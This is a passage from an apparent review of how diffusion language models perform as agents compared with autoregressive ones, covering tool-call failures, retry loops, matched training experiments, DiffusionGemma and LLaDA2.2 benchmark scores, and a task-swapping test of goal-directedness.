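| LLaDA | Diffusion | 5.2 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | Block diffusion | 3.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
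| dLLM-Var | Diffusion | 0.7 | 0 | 5.4 | 34.1 | 0 |

No diffusion model completed a multi-turn tool task, but the autoregressive models rarely did either. The gap on household chores is much stronger evidence of a difference between the two kinds of model.

A typical failure in the simulated worlds was the retry loop, in which an agent takes the same action three or more times in a row. If an agent tries to take a mug from an empty shelf and gets the message that nothing happened, a sensible next step is to look in a cupboard, but the diffusion agents often tried the shelf again. Advice from an autoregressive model barely helped, raising one diffusion agent's success rate from 0.7% to 2.2%.

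With tools, the usual problem was a malformed call. A call has to name the tool and its arguments in JSON, a strict format that needs every bracket and quotation mark in place. A model that fills in several positions at once can easily make mistakes. For example, if a weather tool and a clock tool are equally likely, a model that fills in the name and the argument separately can give the clock tool a weather argument. Even with three automatic format checks in place, only 21% of the outputs became readable and only 14% were correct, so format was not the whole problem.

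Lu and colleagues conclude that filling many positions in parallel weakens the link between each decision and what came before it. But unequal training could also explain their results. After pretraining, LLaDA had only supervised fine-tuning, while the Qwen models had far more extensive training.

Fine-tuning removes much of the gap in tool calling. In *Metacognitive Decoding*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA on records of tool use, after which it scored 66.5% on live requests and 63.6% on non-live ones, compared with the 11.6% and 23.0% that Lu and colleagues measured for the model as released. The two teams used different samples, and the fine-tuning data may have included requests much like those in the test. But LLaDA2.0-mini, a newer converted model, scored 69.7% and 79.4% without that fine-tuning. Diffusion models can evidently learn to write valid tool calls, at least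 for single requests.

### Two agents trained on the same records

Zhen and colleagues came closer to a fair test by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models from Huawei's openPangu family on the same records of agents at work. They ran both models in the same program, in which a planner divides a question into smaller goals, other agents search the web, and a writer assembles the answer.

Ordinary diffusion training doesn't suit agents, so the researchers changed it in two ways. First, they hid tokens only in the action the model had to write, not throughout the record as is normal, because a working agent always sees its history intact. Second, they let tokens in an action use the whole action and the history before it, but not the text after it. A block of tokens can contain the end of an action and the start of the tool's reply, so a model that read the whole block could use the reply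 while learning to write the action that led to it.

They also added an autoregressive loss on the same actions:

Total loss = diffusion loss + 0.5 × autoregressive loss

They argue that without the second term, training is less stable and the model may lose some of its ability to write from left to right. The "diffusion agent" was therefore partly autoregressive, and its developers had adapted its weights from an autoregressive model.

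The test consisted of 110 questions from BrowseComp-ZH, a set of Chinese questions that require long web searches. Each agent had at most 15 turns and a context of 32,000 tokens.

| Measure | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Episodes with an explicit plan | 38% | 62% |
| Turns per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Episodes with an unreadable action | 1.9% | 6.4% |
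| Calibration error | 59% | 66% |

The diffusion agent also finished over 30% faster. Both agents judged their own answers badly, as measured by calibration error, the gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate.

The tie in accuracy is limited evidence that the two agents perform equally well. Each agent answered 17 questions correctly, and with a sample of this size, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 23%. Removing either of the changes to diffusion training reduced the score to 14.5%, a difference of one question. The tie may also depend on the limits on turns and context length. The autoregressive agent used nearly all its 15 turns on average, and it did better on indirectly worded questions when it was allowed more turns and a longer context.

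The diffusion agent produced unreadable actions in about seven episodes and the autoregressive agent in two, so chance could explain much of that difference too. An episode counts as invalid even if the agent later corrects the mistake, so these errors don't necessarily lower accuracy. But in one example, the diffusion agent correctly identified a song and its singer, then made so many faulty tool calls while looking up the singer's pupil that it ran out of room to answer.

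The difference in planning is larger, at roughly 68 episodes against 42, and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Zhen and colleagues believe that diffusion encourages a model to coordinate a whole action before committing to it, whereas an autoregressive model commits one token at a time. On questions that both agents solved, the autoregressive agent corrected conflicts in its reasoning 11 times on average and the diffusion agent twice, though there were at most 17 such questions.

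They also report that each agent did better on different kinds of question. Only one set of group sizes fits all their percentages and the total of 110:

| Kind of question | Questions | Autoregressive correct | Diffusion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain in which each fact leads to the next | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Several conditions to satisfy at once | 25 | 3 | 6 |
| Scattered or conflicting evidence | 15 | 2 | 4 |
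| Indirect wording | 30 | 4 | 3 |

This pattern and diffusion models' good results on Sudoku both fit the hypothesis that diffusion helps a model satisfy many constraints at once. But the differences here are only one to four questions, so the hypothesis needs to be tested on a larger sample.

### A model and its autoregressive source

*DIFFUPLAN* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) compared the diffusion model LLaDA2.0-mini with Ling-mini-2.0, the autoregressive model its developers converted it from. The two have the same architecture, size and tokenizer. The researchers trained both on the same records, with the same supervised fine-tuning schedule and reinforcement learning recipe, then tested them on 1,625 questions that require several Wikipedia searches.

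Zhou and colleagues were mainly interested in how an agent revises its plan. For example, an agent looking for the birthplace of a film's director might plan to identify the director and then look up that person's birthplace. Once it finds the director's name, the second step should include it. Most agents keep the old plan and write a new version further down, so outdated plans pile up in the context. Zhou and colleagues built agents that replace the affected part of the plan in place.

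A diffusion model can revise outdated words in a plan directly. The program masks them, and the model fills in the gaps using the rest of the plan and all the evidence that came later. An autoregressive model writes the replacement from left to right, and the program inserts it into the plan. Either way, the agent ends up with one current plan.

The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap between the words in an agent's answer and those in the correct one.

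| Model | How it revises the plan | F1 | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0-mini (diffusion) | Adds a new version | 47.80 | 411 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini (diffusion) | Edits in place | 50.24 | 338 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 (autoregressive) | Adds a new version | 49.54 | 425 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 (autoregressive) | Edits in place | 50.01 | 357 |

With the usual method, the diffusion agent performed slightly worse than the autoregressive one it was converted from. Editing in place improved the diffusion agent by 2.44 points and the autoregressive one by 0.47, which left the two almost level. It reduced token use similarly for both, so shorter outputs don't explain why the diffusion agent gained more.

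The diffusion agent also gained more from in-place editing when its plan needed more changes. Zhou and colleagues grouped the questions by the changes that the diffusion agent without in-place editing had requested. In-place editing added 0.20 points where that agent had requested no changes, 2.79 where it had requested at least one, and 7.12 where it had requested replanning the steps ahead. This makes it more likely that the benefit comes from rewriting earlier text, although the experiment involved only four agents, one for each combination.

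Training the diffusion agent to edit took some extra work. A gap may need more words than it has masks, so the model can choose either to fill a mask or to split it into two. If two masks have to become four tokens, the first mask can produce one of them and the second three, or two each, or three and one. Ordinary training would pick one of these routes and penalise the others, even though all of them produce the same text. The researchers' loss averages over the routes:

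Edit loss = −log [average over valid routes of p(the model's next choices on that route)]

On a validation set, this raised F1 from 43.5 to 53.1 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which trained only the decisions about when to search, edit or answer, then raised it to 59.0. That stage worked properly only with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Without it, 99.8% of attempts had an invalid format by step 50. When all the attempts in a group fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

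This is the best-matched comparison of agents so far, but it tests a model converted to diffusion rather than one trained with diffusion from scratch. It also covers only short plans and one pair of models. Its clearest lesson is that a diffusion agent may be at a disadvantage in a program designed for models that can only add text at the end.

### The same weights with two samplers

DiffusionGemma allows a different kind of comparison, because the converted model can still write from left to right. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives scores for the original Gemma 4 and for the converted weights with each sampler. The agent tests come from τ²-Bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. These are the scores when the models reasoned in text before answering:

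| Simulated business | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Airline | 76.0 | 72.0 | 69.0 |
| Telecom | 43.0 | 33.8 | 28.1 |
| Average | 68.2 | 60.4 | 56.2 |

DiffusionGemma scores 12 points lower than Gemma 4. About 8 of those points remain when DiffusionGemma writes from left to right, so they come from the change in its weights. The other 4 come from the way it generates text. Without written reasoning, the averages are 54.7 for Gemma 4, 47.7 for DiffusionGemma writing from left to right, and 46.2 for DiffusionGemma generating text by diffusion, so the generation method accounts for only 1.5 of the 8.5 points lost.

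The new objective accounts for only part of the change in weights. Google DeepMind started from the fully fine-tuned Gemma 4 and used less than a tenth as many training tokens as the original model. In the first stage, the model learned uniform diffusion on blocks of 256 tokens. The second stage combined reinforcement learning with training to finish each block in fewer steps. This made the model about four times faster per pass through the network and its outputs nearly half as long. On a set of mathematics, science and programming tests, DiffusionGemma averaged about 4,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 7,200 for Gemma 4.

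Shorter reasoning could explain part of the weaker performance on agent tasks, since the team acknowledges that the model loses some of the benefit of long reasoning. The team also blames brief supervised fine-tuning, the emphasis on speed, and design choices and data inherited from an autoregressive model. A slower version with more diffusion training might do better.

The comparison between samplers has fewer confounds because the weights are identical. But the samplers differ in more than the order in which they write tokens, since only diffusion mode lets tokens use later ones in the same block. On these tasks, that extra information did not make up for the performance lost by generating many tokens at once.

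### Diffusion models built to be agents

None of these experiments shows how good a diffusion model can become as an agent when its developers train it mainly to be one. inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash* is a better guide. It has 100 billion parameters and a context window of 128,000 tokens, and its developers trained it using a reinforcement learning method like LLaDA2.1's, with rewards from agent tasks. They compare it with Ling-2.6-flash, an autoregressive model.

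| Benchmark | LLaDA2.2-flash | Ling-2.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 80.33 | 76.36 |
| MCP-Atlas | 46.21 | 41.12 |
| PinchBench | 81.66 | 81.30 |
| Claw-Eval | 64.22 | 64.56 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.10 | 31.88 |
| BFCL-V4 | 60.78 | 66.81 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 25.00 | 33.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.28 | 61.20 |

The diffusion model was ahead in customer service and behind in most of the programming and tool-calling tests. The largest gap, on SWE-bench Verified, is one of the least reliable. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and the result depends partly on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. LLaDA2.2-flash used Claude Code, while Ling's score came from an earlier report that used OpenHands. Ling's τ²-Bench score also came from that report. inclusionAI ran both models with the same scaffold on SWE-bench Pro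 and SWE-bench Multilingual, where Ling led by 1.8 and 8.7 points.

LLaDA2.2 and Ling-2.6-flash were trained differently, and inclusionAI doesn't present Ling-2.6-flash as the source of LLaDA2.2's weights, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion. The scores do show that a diffusion model can work as an agent over many turns.

LLaDA2.2-flash can also insert and delete tokens while it writes. If a draft reads "Anna boils eggs" instead of "Anna boils two eggs", a model that can only replace tokens has to rewrite everything after the missing word, because each later word is one place too early. A model that can insert tokens only has to add "two". This seems well suited to tool calls, where a single missing bracket makes the whole call unreadable.

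Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Replacement*, tested the method on a smaller model, LLaDA2.1-Mini. To create training examples, they compared the model's draft with the correct text and found the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order. They used the mismatches in the gaps between these shared tokens to identify where to insert, delete or replace tokens. They also gave the model some of its own mistakes to correct, so that training resembled actual use.

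Wang and colleagues' model averaged 57.1 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 54.9 for a version that had the same base model and data but could only replace tokens. On tool calling, however, it scored slightly lower, at 64.9 compared with 65.4. Editing is therefore probably not the main reason LLaDA2.2-flash does well as an agent. Training on agent tasks is a more likely reason, although Wang and colleagues used a smaller model and no reinforcement learning.

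Outside tests of other diffusion models were much less favourable. In *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several models on SWE-bench Verified. DiffusionGemma scored 18.7%, the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion scored 0.8%, and their own 8-billion-parameter model, Uno, scored 68.4%. They had an interest in showing Uno at its best, and they limited Nemotron to 8,192 tokens of output, a serious handicap in long programming tasks, while allowing DiffusionGemma 131,072.

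Uno shows why "diffusion" and "autoregressive" are poor labels for how an agent will behave. Its main weights learn by next-token prediction, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Between the last two stages, Sahoo and colleagues temporarily freeze those weights and train a small extra set to draft several tokens at once by diffusion. The main weights check each draft and keep the longest part that passes a statistical test. This test guarantees that Uno generates each text with the same probability as the autoregressive model alone, so diffusion makes Uno faster without changing how it tends to behave.

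Diffusion models have scored from 0.8% to 49.3% on SWE-bench Verified, though under different test conditions. That range is far wider than any difference between the matched agents in the studies by Zhen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. Someone choosing an agent would learn more from its size and later training than from whether it uses diffusion.

### Does the action depend on the goal?

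Nearly all these results measure competence. An agent that leaves out a bracket fails, however hard it was trying to complete the task. The diffusion agent in Zhen and colleagues' experiment differed in planning style, writing explicit plans more often, but a written plan doesn't show how persistently an agent will pursue its goal. The extra plans also did not lead to more correct answers.

Everitt and colleagues' measure compares what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow, so it could in principle separate goal-directedness from ability. If a diffusion agent were worse at writing tool calls but solved as many questions as an autoregressive agent, it might score as more goal-directed. This can't be calculated yet because nobody has measured these agents' separate skills.

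A simpler test is to change the goal and see whether the agent's preferred action changes. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 208 situations from the household simulation in which an agent was stuck repeating a failed action. They paired each failed action with a reasonable alternative, then replaced the task with ten others in turn while keeping the history and both actions the same. They recorded which action the model gave the higher probability.

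Changing the task reversed LLaDA's preference in 6.6% of cases and an autoregressive Qwen model's preference in 44.4%. On average, LLaDA favoured the failed action whatever the task. In these situations, its choice depended much more on what had just happened than on the task.

This is the most direct evidence about goal-directedness in any of the agent studies, but it has several weaknesses. All the situations came from retry loops, so they don't show how LLaDA behaves when it isn't stuck. A Qwen model chose the alternative actions, which may have made Qwen look more responsive to the task. The ideal rate is unknown, because the same action can be right for two different tasks. LLaDA and Qwen also differ in their data and fine-tuning, not only in their objectives.

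Qiu and colleagues attribute the loops to the sampler. Ni and colleagues found that low-confidence remasking tends to delay real choices, and after a failure, the easiest action to write is the one already in the context. The sampler probably contributes, since Lu and colleagues reduced one model's failures by changing its sampler. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the task-swapping test used LLaDA's probabilities under random masks rather than text from that sampler, and those probabilities still depended little on the task.

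Their remedy assumes that the model inflates the probability of a familiar action by the same factor whatever the task is:

p(action | state, task) ∝ p_undistorted(action | state, task) × e^ε(state, action)

The factor ε doesn't depend on the task, so the researchers ask how likely the task is given the action, rather than which action is likely given the task. A masked diffusion model can estimate the task's likelihood by hiding words in the task description and predicting them.

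Suppose an undistorted model would give a new action a probability of 0.8 and the failed action 0.2 for the real task, and the reverse for some other task. Suppose also that the distortion multiplies the weight of the failed action by 9 for both tasks. For the real task, the weights become 0.8 and 1.8, so the model chooses the failed action 69% of the time. If the two tasks were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the real task a probability of 92% after the new action and 42% after the failed one. Asking which action makes the real task more probable therefore favours the new action.

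At each step, the agent samples 20 possible actions and chooses among them, favouring those that make the task description most probable. This method needs no further training. It reduced repetition in all 16 combinations of model, simulation and sampling temperature, and raised the success rate in 13 of them. In the best case for LLaDA, success on household chores rose from 8.7% to 16.2%. For its successor, iLLaDA, success on the grid tasks rose from 11.6% to 20.2% in one setting. Favouring actions by their ordinary probability usually worked less well, so the gain didn't come only from having more options.

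The method assumes that a model's forward and reverse predictions agree with each other, which is only partly true of real models. Even so, the improvement suggests that LLaDA had useful knowledge about which actions suited the task, and that its normal way of choosing actions didn't use all of it. This fits Everitt and colleagues' idea of low goal-directedness better than it fits a simple lack of ability. Unused knowledge explains only part of the poor performance, though, because both models still failed at most of the tasks.

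The same test would be more informative on matched models. Zhou and colleagues' four agents are good candidates because they learned from the same records. Running the test on a native diffusion model and an autoregressive model with the same pretraining data and fine-tuning would show whether diffusion training itself makes a model's actions depend less on its task.
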